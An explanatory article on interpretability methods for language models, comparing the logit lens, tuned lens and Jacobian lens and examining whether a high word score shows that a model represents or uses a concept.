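# Whether a high logit-lens score shows that a language model represents a concept, and how causal intervention tests it

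## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it converts the text into long lists of numbers. The model learns to compute these numbers during training, and they have no labels, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. One of their simplest tools is the logit lens, a formula that converts the numbers from some point partway through the computation into a score for every word the model could produce. Researchers then look at the highest-scoring words.

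Those lists can include the solution to a riddle the model is working on, even if the model never writes it. A high score alone cannot settle whether the model is representing the concept the word names, or whether the word shows what the model is thinking. Experimenters therefore also intervene by changing the numbers in the middle of the computation and observing the effect on the output.

### From text to scores

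Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, digits and punctuation marks. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives "crookedly" in pieces that include "ook" and "edly". A lens scores individual tokens, so a concept whose name takes several tokens has no score of its own.

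Each token occupies a position in the sequence. At each position a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, keeps a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers of fixed length. In the largest version of GPT-2 the list has 1,600 entries, and in many newer models it has several thousand. This vector is the residual stream. At the start it holds little more than a code for the token at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers (48 in the largest GPT-2), and each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it on:

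new h = old h + update

Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions. Layers add to the vector rather than replace it, so what an early layer writes can remain available many layers later. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues describe the residual stream as a shared memory. The residual stream's value at one layer and one position is a hidden state, which a lens takes as input.

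After the last layer the model turns the vector into a prediction. It normalises the vector, which mostly means rescaling it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one row of numbers per token. For a token t with row wₜ, the result is

zₜ = wₜ · h

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The resulting score, zₜ, is the token's logit. It is large when h points in much the same direction as wₜ. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

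pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. Adding 100 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the other logits.

### One prompt

Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". A person would work out that the animal is a spider, then recall how many legs spiders have. Researchers call this a two-hop prompt because the answer depends on an intermediate concept that the text never states.

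When Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to the middle layers, "spider" ranked highly. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and it doesn't make sense as the next word after "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The score is therefore hard to explain as a prediction of the next token, and the natural interpretation is that the lens detected the first of the two steps.

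*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports something similar in a much smaller model, a 34-layer version of Google's open model Gemma. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The older logit lens gave tentative continuations such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers it covered, showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and reached "eight" at layer 29. The newer Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues, showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" took over. Since the model and prompt were the same for both lenses, the top-ranked word depends on the choice of lens as well as on the hidden state, which is a first reason to be careful about what that word proves.

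The list is also consistent with a more ordinary explanation of the spider result. Texts about webs tend to mention spiders, so a network trained on them might raise the score of "spider" whenever webs come up, but get from "legs" and "webs" to "8" without using "spider".

### Concepts as directions

A vector is usually thought to represent a concept, such as spiders, as a direction. A list of 1,600 numbers marks a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers, so no single number has to mean anything by itself. If there is a spider direction, a hidden state contains more of the concept the further it extends in that direction, and adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction inserts or removes the concept.

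This is the linear representation hypothesis. It owes much to Mikolov and colleagues, who observed in 2013 that in the vectors earlier networks assigned to words, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though the same step led from male to female in both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularising the phrase, and counts two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

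*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) sets out a simple formal version, in which the hidden state is a sum with one vector for each concept present:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

In an example from *How to track your tangent space* (2026), the vector for "Paris" might be the sum of those for "France", "capital cities" and "art", with nothing from "baseball". Researchers generally suppose that a model has many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. In that case the concept vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another, only nearly so, and a measurement along one picks up traces of others. Storing a concept is therefore different from reading it off, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats the two as separate parts of the hypothesis. It shows mathematically that even if a model must both store and retrieve concepts linearly, the number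 it can hold grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A model therefore has room for a spider direction, but that doesn't prove that training created one.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction. Lee and colleagues list findings against this, including that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, but accepts that there is abundant evidence that directions approximate some concepts people can recognise. Most lens work needs this weaker claim, which Lee and colleagues complain is hard to refute, since success with one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models.

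An example from their survey shows how much the result can depend on which concept researchers test for. Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello, using probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a property from hidden states. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The hidden states already contained this information, but the researchers had first tested for it under a different description. A lens offers less choice of concepts than a probe, because it can describe hidden states only with tokens from the vocabulary.

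### Three claims

A high score for "spider" can lead people to assert three quite different things.

The most modest claim is that a readout scores the word highly. A readout is any quantity computed from a hidden state without altering the model's run, such as a lens score. Anyone with the same model, prompt and lens can repeat the calculation and get the same number, but this doesn't establish what the number means.

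A stronger claim is that the model encodes the concept as a distinct unit or direction. Finding a "spider" direction in the lens doesn't support this, because a lens has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that name no concept. Evidence that the hidden state moves along that direction when spiders are relevant, but not when the text only concerns webs or insects, would support it. There are also general reasons to expect such directions. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Neel Nanda wrote at Anthropic's request, argues that a model solving a problem in several steps has to keep the intermediate results somewhere, and that the residual stream is the only passage from one layer to the next. If many parts of the network write a concept and many others read it, using a single consistent direction is efficient. Nanda notes, however, that a concept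 passed only from one specific circuit to another may not use the common direction. He also notes that concepts and tokens are very unlikely to match one to one. For example, many models give each digit its own token, yet a model that has just computed twenty-two probably has a direction for twenty-two.

The strongest claim is that this direction controls what the model does. In the spider prompt, the number of legs in the answer would then depend on how far the hidden state extends along the "spider" direction. This claim could be false even if the model encodes the concept. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its own research, compares that possibility to a scoreboard, which follows a game but has no effect on it. Observing the hidden state can't show whether the direction affects the answer, so testing the claim requires editing the hidden state along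 that direction.

Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues that divides the linear representation hypothesis into three statements about pairs such as "king" and "queen": that all pairs differing in a given concept share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles between vectors, unifies the three statements, so that a concept a probe can measure is also one an added vector can change. But their analysis covers only the last layer, just before the unembedding matrix. The "spider" reading comes from the middle layers, and "spider" has no natural counterpart in the way that "king" has "queen". An experiment therefore has to test whether adding a vector can change the concept that such a reading measures.

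### From a 2020 blog post to production models

In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, a way to read a model's middle layers as words. It takes the final step of GPT-2, which turns the last vector into logits, and applies it to earlier layers. *Week 1*, the opening page of Northeastern's course on interpretability, lists the post as foundational. The resulting word lists made sense surprisingly often. Very early layers sometimes produced nonsense, later ones produced words of the right general type, and the model's final top word was often already ranked first well before the last layer. At one point, after the words "model with 175", the middle layers ranked "million" first and the last layers ranked a comma first.

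Nostalgebraist treated these words as the model's running guess at the next token, and warned that they show only some of what the hidden states contain. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found the method useful but often brittle and built a trained replacement, also to track how the model's prediction develops from layer to layer. Interpreting "spider" as an unspoken step in a calculation goes beyond tracking predictions, because the word is not a guess at the next token.

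That more ambitious reading reached a wide public on 6 July 2026, when Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens. It ranks words by how strongly a hidden state would, on average over many contexts, dispose the model to say them now or later. They ran it on models that Anthropic had released as products, chiefly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary describes a word that the lens picks out as being "on its mind", and presents the method as a way to see what Claude is thinking but not saying. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) quoted a company video that made the same claim: "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us." Within days Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a post from a site that hosts interpretability tools, offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so anyone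 could produce such a list for a model and prompt of their choice.

Anthropic had by then used the lens in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, which makes mistakes in interpreting it more serious. If a word like "manipulation" ranks highly while a model edits a file, an auditor needs to know whether the word reflects a plan that is guiding the model's behavior or only a topic that the text has brought up. In its summary, Anthropic cautions that a concept can appear in the readout while the model does the actual computation elsewhere. Nanda, who reviews the research favorably overall, expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses, and expects many false positives, some from errors in the method and some from people misreading its output.

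## How a lens turns a hidden state into word scores

The logit lens applies the last step of the model's own computation to a hidden state h from an earlier layer. With W_U standing for the unembedding matrix, the formula is

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Softmax never changes the order of the tokens, so the ranking depends only on the scores that go into it. The score of token t is

zₜ = wₜ · norm(h)

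where wₜ is that token's row of W_U. Normalisation complicates this only slightly. In most current models it divides h by a measure of its overall size and multiplies each entry by a fixed weight. The division affects every token's score equally, and the fixed weights could just as well belong to wₜ. (GPT-2's version also subtracts the average of the entries and adds a fixed vector, which gives each token a head start that has nothing to do with h.) Up to normalisation, then, each score is a dot product between the hidden state and one fixed vector, the token's lens vector. "Spider" tops the list when h has a larger dot product with the "spider" vector than with any other.

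The formula returns a ranked list of words for any vector of the right length, even a random one. Some word always ranks first, so the ranking alone doesn't show that a concept is present.

### The assumption of shared coordinates

Multiplying a middle layer's state by W_U makes sense only if that layer uses the same coordinates as the final one. Layer 20, for example, must store "spider" along the same direction from which the last step reads it. Training does not enforce this, because it optimizes the final logits, and the middle layers can use any encoding that later layers can decode.

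The residual stream gives a reason to expect at least partial agreement. Since layers only add to it, the final state is

h_final = h + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

where the u's are the updates from the layers still to come. Leaving normalisation aside, a token's final logit is then

wₜ · h_final = wₜ · h + wₜ · u₁ + … + wₜ · uₙ

The logit lens computes the first term and drops the rest. In the last few layers it drops little, so the approximation is good. In an early layer it drops nearly all the updates. Much of the information in an early state may also be there for later layers to use. A later layer can read that information from one direction and write its result along another, and only the result has to align with W_U.

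The logit lens works decently on several sizes of GPT-2, but on GPT-Neo, an open model family with a similar design, it lists very unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. The *Tuned Lens* software documentation gives the usual explanation, that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next.

A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggests that representations are more alike across layers than this diagnosis implies. Besides its attention block, each layer contains a block of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the current state. A neuron multiplies its number by one fixed vector and adds the product to the residual stream (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test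 whether they still meant the same thing, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. For instance, one neuron in layer 28 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds "John" whether the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the last of the four Gospels.

If every layer encoded the residual stream differently, moving an output in this way should have scrambled its meaning. The finding therefore counts against wholesale rotation. Shone and Dunlap list Belrose and colleagues' paper among the earlier evidence for such rotation. But the logit lens needs a stronger assumption than the finding supports, because the finding covers only "most layers", and middle layers could share coordinates with one another without sharing them with W_U. Another possible reason early states produce nonsense is that they don't yet contain much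 that a single word could describe.

### The tuned lens

If a layer's coordinates differ from the final layer's, one remedy is to learn a translation between them. The tuned lens puts a fitted map in front of the model's last step:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

The matrix A can rotate and stretch the hidden state, and the vector b, called the bias, shifts it. Each layer has its own A and b. Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and adjusted A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output probabilities. They measured closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

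Belrose and colleagues chose this target because they think of each layer as slightly revising a running prediction of the next token, and they want the lens to show that prediction at each stage. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, they found the tuned lens more predictive and less biased than the logit lens. They could also detect malicious inputs with high accuracy from how the tuned lens's predictions changed across layers. Their causal experiments indicated that the tuned lens relies on features similar to those the model uses.

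The same target makes the tuned lens poorly suited to finding unspoken intermediate steps. Suppose a hidden state contains "spider" and the model will eventually answer "8". Training penalises the lens for ranking "spider" first and rewards it for ranking "8" first, whether or not the model has worked out the answer by that layer. This encourages the lens to use any early clue that helps predict the answer.

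### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also applies a matrix before the last step, but it computes that matrix from derivatives instead of fitting it to the model's output. If you change one entry of a hidden state by a tiny amount and let the rest of the network run, every entry of the final state will change a little. The Jacobian matrix lists these changes, per unit of change in the hidden state, for each entry you could change. If the hidden states have 5,000 entries, the matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns.

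Gurnee and colleagues average this table over many contexts. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where t is the position of the nudged hidden state and t′ is any position from t onwards. The average runs over t, t′ and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from material similar to the model's training data. The lens is then

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

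A token's lens vector is its row of the product W_U J_ℓ, so the score is still a dot product between the hidden state and one vector per token, but with different vectors.

In a made-up model with two-entry hidden states, the unembedding row for "spider" is (1, 0), the row for "web" is (0, 1), and a middle layer's state is (1, 3). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 and "web" a score of 3. But the later layers swap the two entries, so a small change to the second entry in the middle layer appears in the first entry at the end, and vice versa. Multiplying by J turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), which gives "spider" a score of 3 and "web" a score of 1. The logit lens reverses these scores because it applies the unembedding rows to the middle layer's state without accounting for the swap.

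Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, turns the formula back into softmax(W_U norm(h)). The logit lens is therefore the special case in which a nudge at layer ℓ arrives at the end unaltered. The residual stream explains when this is nearly right. At the nudged position itself, the derivative is

∂h_final / ∂h = I + (effect of the nudge on all later updates)

where I is the identity matrix. The logit lens keeps I and ignores the second part. As fewer layers remain, the second part shrinks, along with any effect on later positions, since only attention can carry information from one position to another. After the last layer J is just a multiple of the identity, normalisation removes the multiple, and the two lenses coincide. The identity case also gives programmers a simple check on their code. The write-up *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* used it to confirm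 that its J-lens with J set to the identity produced exactly the logit lens's output.

The method depends on averaging Jacobians over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a Jacobian from a single prompt combines the model's general tendency to output a word when a direction is active with the particular way the model uses that direction in that prompt. They want only the general tendency, and they expect the prompt-specific uses to average out over a thousand texts.

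A second important choice is to include later positions. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* illustrates this with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". By the time a model has processed "Jordan", it has retrieved many facts about him, including his links to basketball and Chicago. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later. A derivative that covers later positions can connect the stored fact with that later word, while the logit lens scores words only as candidates for the next token.

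It is less clear how much this second choice matters. Gurnee and colleagues tried variants that counted only the present position or only later ones, along with several other changes, and judged the results fairly consistent. In the review, Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's advantage to later tokens, because in the same tests the version limited to the present position beats the logit lens only mildly. He adds that its readouts from somewhat earlier layers look better by eye, but the tests barely reflect this because an intermediate counts as found if it appears at any layer.

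Computing the lens takes one backward pass (the standard procedure for computing derivatives) per entry of the hidden state for each batch of text. This is practical because the average stabilizes after a few sequences. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, ten sequences were enough to beat both older lenses, and increasing the number to 1,000 brought modest gains. Nanda's team used 25 sequences for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. For a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, computing the lens from four sequences took about an hour on eight high-end chips, and the result seemed to perform reasonably.

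### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same prompts. One was a two-hop prompt with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate "Mars". Through successive layers, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards.

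The tuned lens also skipped ahead to the output on other prompts. It gave the next letter for a protein sequence, and blank space for a poem and a face drawn in text characters. The intermediates were sometimes still on its list. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but ranked below guesses at the output. On the protein and the face, the logit lens produced mostly noise until the last few layers, while the J-lens gave a coherent series of words. Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the weaknesses of the older lenses, so the results show what can go wrong but are little evidence of how often it does.

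The comparison used six sets of prompts, covering two-hop facts, word associations, translation, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. Each prompt had an intermediate, known in advance, that appeared neither in the text nor as the predicted next token. A lens scored a hit at k if the intermediate was among its top k words at any layer. The overall score summarised the hit rate over a range of k, with 1 for a lens that always ranked the intermediate first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its margin over the logit lens was modest for two-hop facts and associations and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last and almost never found the intermediate on associations and poetry. The next token in those two sets was a full stop or a line break, so a lens fitted to the output had nothing informative to predict.

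On two-hop facts, such as the spider example, the older and simpler logit lens does nearly as well. Gurnee and colleagues themselves call it a very useful tool in practice. Counting a hit at any layer favours the logit lens, because an intermediate that is still present in late layers will show up once the coordinates agree, as "spider" did in Gemma.

Results on other models are mixed. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, ran the same six sets on a small Qwen model and found the J-lens ahead on all of them, scoring 0.781 against 0.432 on misspelled words. Nanda's team had to write new prompts for its larger Qwen model. It reproduced the results for translation and misspellings but not for poetry or arithmetic, and Nanda writes in his review that experimenter error or a weaker model may be the cause. On GPT-2, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found the logit lens better at all 11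 layers it compared. At the lowest of these layers, the target token ranked 43rd with the logit lens and 2,759th with the J-lens. GPT-2 may be too small to carry out many unspoken steps for a lens to find, but the result is a reason not to assume that the newer lens is better everywhere.

The ranking reverses when the lenses are judged by how well they predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training guarantees, and in Gurnee and colleagues' measurements the J-lens is worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this a virtue because they built the J-lens to expose intermediate content. Their view is reasonable, since the lenses that are better at finding intermediates are worse at prediction. However, a word at the top of a J-lens list is therefore not a forecast of what the model will say next.

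In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, layers 0 to 33, no two lenses agree on the top word, and none produces meaningful lists. Yet the tuned lens's vectors point in almost the same direction as the logit lens's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The tuned lens predicts the output better at these layers only because of b, the part of its map that is the same for every prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b, the difference between the two readouts almost disappeared. Better prediction at these layers is therefore not evidence that the lens has extracted anything from the hidden state.

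The J-lens's vectors in that region are nearly perpendicular to those of the logit lens and the tuned lens. Between about layers 38 and 58, their cosine similarity with the logit lens's vectors rises quickly from near zero to around 0.7. The top words of the J-lens and the logit lens still mostly differ in these layers, and this is where an intermediate most often appears in the J-lens's readout but not in the logit lens's. From about layer 62 to layer 92, the J-lens and logit-lens readouts converge, while the tuned lens continues to show the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three lenses give the model's next-token prediction.

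These figures seem to conflict with the neuron study, since vectors that turn so far suggest that the coordinates change between layers. But the early J-lens vectors are crowded into a small part of the available space. Averaging derivatives through most of the network may have lost the distinctions between many words, which would make the early vectors poor estimates of directions that hardly change. The two studies also used different models.

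### Why fitting to the output and taking derivatives give different answers

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the rest of the network with a linear map, but only the tuned lens skips to the answer. Nanda's review attributes this difference to what each map computes. He describes the tuned lens as a regression, which gives the best guess at the final state given, for example, that the context involves basketball. Such contexts tend to lead to team names, cities and other related things, so the regression associates the basketball direction with all of them, including results that later layers have yet to compute.

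A derivative measures how much more likely the model would become to say each word if the hidden state contained slightly more of the concept "basketball" and everything else stayed the same. Nanda argues that such a small change doesn't trigger further computation, so the result is close to what the state currently contains. Correlated concepts don't affect the result because the change doesn't include them.

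Averaging over texts keeps the answer out of the lens's reading. The small size of the nudge can't fully explain the answer's absence, because even a small nudge can link Mars to "red" on a single prompt. Suppose a later neuron becomes active only when a state contains both Mars and a request for a colour, and then raises the score of "red". On a prompt that asks for the colour of Mars, the neuron is already active, so slightly more Mars raises that score slightly, and the derivative is above zero. On nearly all other prompts, the neuron is off and the derivative through it is zero. If the neuron is active on 10 texts out of 1,000, with a derivative of 1 each time, the average is 0.01. The direct route through the residual stream, by which more Mars now means more "Mars" at the end, can be open in every text, so averaging need not weaken it.

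The lens therefore depends on which texts are used. A computation that runs in most contexts would remain after the averaging and appear in the readout, however small the nudge. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the texts and positions they included and found no meaningful improvement over their default, which suggests the lens is not very sensitive to moderate changes of this kind.

### What an average derivative establishes

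The J-lens is more plausibly causal than most methods of finding concept directions. A probe, for example, picks up whatever distinguishes one set of labelled hidden states from another, including properties the model never uses. The Jacobian measures how changes to a hidden state propagate through the layers that follow. If a direction had no effect on later computation in any of the thousand texts, it would contribute nothing to any J-lens score.

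This seems to help when researchers edit hidden states. For each lens, Gurnee and colleagues took the vector for the intermediate in a two-hop prompt and deleted the hidden state's component along that vector. Deleting the J-lens component changed the output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as deleting the logit-lens or tuned-lens component. Swapping one intermediate for another also changed the model's answer more often with J-lens vectors, in all three model sizes they tested. This evidence suggests that J-lens vectors lie closer to the directions the model computes with. However, a twofold difference between lenses doesn't show that any particular high score matters, and the researchers had to run the edits to find that difference.

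The derivative used to compute a score was calculated from other texts. When someone applies the lens to a hidden state, the matrix J replaces all the later layers, so the score doesn't take into account what those layers do with this state on this prompt. Two prompts that produced the same hidden state at one position would get identical word lists there, even if the surrounding text led the later layers to rely on "spider" in one case and ignore it in the other.

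Averaging over contexts can also make the lens understate or overstate a direction's effect. If strengthening a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the effects cancel, and the lens misses a direction that matters in every context. If a direction has a strong effect in only a minority of contexts, it still adds to the word's score in the others, where it may have no effect.

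A derivative also describes only very small changes. Transformers contain many components that switch on past a threshold, so removing a concept entirely or adding a lot of it may have effects that the derivative doesn't predict. The J-lens nevertheless multiplies the derivative by the entire hidden state, which is a large change. It also omits the constant term that a proper linear approximation of the later layers would include to account for the starting point of the changes. The scores therefore indicate which words the contents of the state tend to promote, but they don't estimate the probabilities of those words in this run, even though softmax makes them look like probabilities.

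Improving the average does not remove these limits. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the J-lens. Their J++ lens sorts the hidden states at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. J++ also uses the R-lens variant's method of propagating effects backwards, and filters out spurious words afterwards. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediates more reliably than either predecessor. But J++ still uses one matrix per layer for every prompt, and the learned weights make the choice of derivatives depend partly on how readable their output is. A survey of lenses, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), defines their output as only "maybe causally relevant".

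In the spider prompt, the difference between a score and an effect on the answer comes down to two expressions. The J-lens score for "spider" is, up to normalisation,

w_spider · J h

The question of whether the model relies on "spider" to reach "8" concerns, for a small change, a different quantity:

w_8 · J_here v_spider

Here v_spider is the "spider" direction and J_here is the derivative on this prompt, from the middle layer to the position where the model answers. The score measures a general tendency to say "spider" and doesn't measure any effect on "8". The second expression could be zero while the first is large, for instance if the model got the answer directly from "webs" and "legs".

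## Why a word can score highly when its concept is not represented

The score for "spider" can be high even if the hidden state contains no spider concept. The dot product behind the score can be large because the state contains something similar, because the token's vector produces a high score with almost any state, or because the model is about to write the word. Anyone who reads enough word lists will also find some words that fit by chance. Researchers can check for each of these explanations without editing the model.

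### Overlapping vectors

Suppose that hidden states have only two entries, that the lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0) and that the vector for "web" is (0.8, 0.6). A state that contains only "web" is then (0.8, 0.6), and the scores are

spider: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8

web: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1

The word "spider" scores 0.8 when the state contains "web" but not "spider". Doubling the amount of "web" raises that score to 1.6. A state that contains one unit of "spider" and nothing else gives "spider" a score of only 1, so no cutoff on the score can separate states that contain "spider" from states that don't.

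Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at each comma. After the single word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". A few words into a list from one category, nearly all 80 words ranked in the top 25 in at least one of the middle layers, although the model had not yet read most of them. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read ranked this highly at any comma. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through the vectors of its members. If so, a high score for "whale" is evidence of something like "sea animals" and doesn't show that the model represents whales in particular.

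One way to correct for overlap is to work out how much of each word the state contains, taking all the words together. If the state contains an amount a of "spider" and an amount b of "web", the two scores are

s = a + 0.8b

w = 0.8a + b

and solving for a gives

a = (s − 0.8w) / 0.36

With s = 0.8 and w = 1, the amount of "spider" is correctly zero. A real vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has entries, so many different combinations of words add up to the same state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore search for a combination of a few words, all in positive amounts, that comes close to the state. This usually gives a less repetitive list than the top scores, but it can still pick a word similar to the right one. In a sum with 21 as an intermediate result, the procedure also selected "26" and "29". Gurnee and colleagues think this can happen while a representation is still forming,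 because the procedure chooses words greedily, layer by layer.

Unrelated vectors also overlap slightly. Two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014 in absolute value, but the best match among 100,000 random directions would reach about 0.06. So for any state, some word will fit better than a typical unrelated word just by chance. To account for this, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding words to their combination until another word improved the fit no more than random directions did. This happened after a median of about 25 words in the middle layers, and almost immediately in the first third of the network.

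Matched prompts, which differ only in whether they involve the concept, test more directly whether related words explain a score. In one pair from Gurnee and colleagues, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is" in that remark, the J-lens listed "safely" and "safe" for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. Only the dose differed, so overlap with "pain" or "Tylenol" can't explain the difference. For the same model before it was trained as an assistant, the lens listed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses, which counts against the explanation that large doses go with warnings in the training data.

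The conclusion depends on what the comparison prompt leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues also told models to concentrate on a topic, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. Words for the topic topped the readout nearly as often when the prompt merely mentioned the topic as when it gave this instruction, so the high scores mostly show that the topic had come up. These words almost never topped the readout when the prompt left out both the instruction and the topic, and that comparison alone would suggest that the model was following the instruction.

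A word that passes these checks is decodable, meaning that a fixed readout recovers something from the state that varies with the concept. Oliver's Notes' *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, a short online explainer, calls this the weakest claim people make about such readings. In the Tylenol example, the state for the overdose extends further towards "unsafe" than the state for the normal dose. This difference does not show whether the model has a separate direction for "unsafe" or a broader one for danger that raises "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" together.

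### Words that score well almost everywhere

Some tokens score highly whatever the text is about. A token's score is the sum of the hidden state's entries, each multiplied by the matching entry in the token's vector. In many models, a few hidden-state entries, called outlier dimensions, are far larger than the rest. If one of these is close to 100 on every prompt and the matching entry in a token's vector is 0.05, the token gains about 5 points on every prompt.

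The tokens that outlier dimensions favour tend to be common ones. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that, for these tokens, 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to the final logits as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. When a different word suits the context better, the other dimensions outweigh this boost. A lens applied to a middle layer decodes the state before the later layers have updated it, so its scores may include the boost but not the updates that would have cancelled it. That would help explain why early layers often give frequent tokens, as reported in Oliver's Notes. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement*, Kongmanee (2025) also warns that a few tokens can dominate logit-lens output without reflecting the underlying state.

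A related problem in nearest-neighbour searches among long vectors is that a few points, called hubs, are close to a very large number of others. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that when a language model compares its last hidden state with the vocabulary, the hubs are frequent tokens that suit the context, so they aren't noise. In other comparisons between vectors in these models, the hubs generally were noise, and the paper advises correcting for them. A lens applies the model's last step to states on which the model never uses it, so the lens's hubs may not suit the context as well.

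The length of a token's vector also affects its score. If two vectors are equally unrelated to the state but one is twice as long, its chance scores will be twice as large, whether positive or negative. A top-ten list shows only the high scores, so it will include the longer vector more often. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* raises this as a possible reason why English words score highly on prompts in other languages.

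The failed attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 shows several of these effects at once. Its main test used 60 prompts that were not used to compute the J-lens, and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token at each of 11 layers. The median rank with the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. With the J-lens, it was in the thousands in the early layers and fell to between about 5 and 38 only in the last two. The J-lens did better than the logit lens at none of the 11 layers, and computing it from 150 texts instead of 30 made no difference. On a GPT-2 model about three times as large, the J-lens did better at 1 of 23 layers, where the two ranks differed by one.

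This test measured next-token prediction, so the result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' own. A second test measured prediction of the tokens one to five places further on, which the J-lens should predict well. Its result is harder to reconcile with their account. At layer 9, the J-lens gave these tokens probabilities several thousand times lower than the logit lens did. The comparison is harsh on the J-lens, whose scores are not meant as probability estimates, but the gap was no smaller for more distant tokens, and in the larger model it grew with distance. The replication did not test whether either lens could find an unspoken intermediate.

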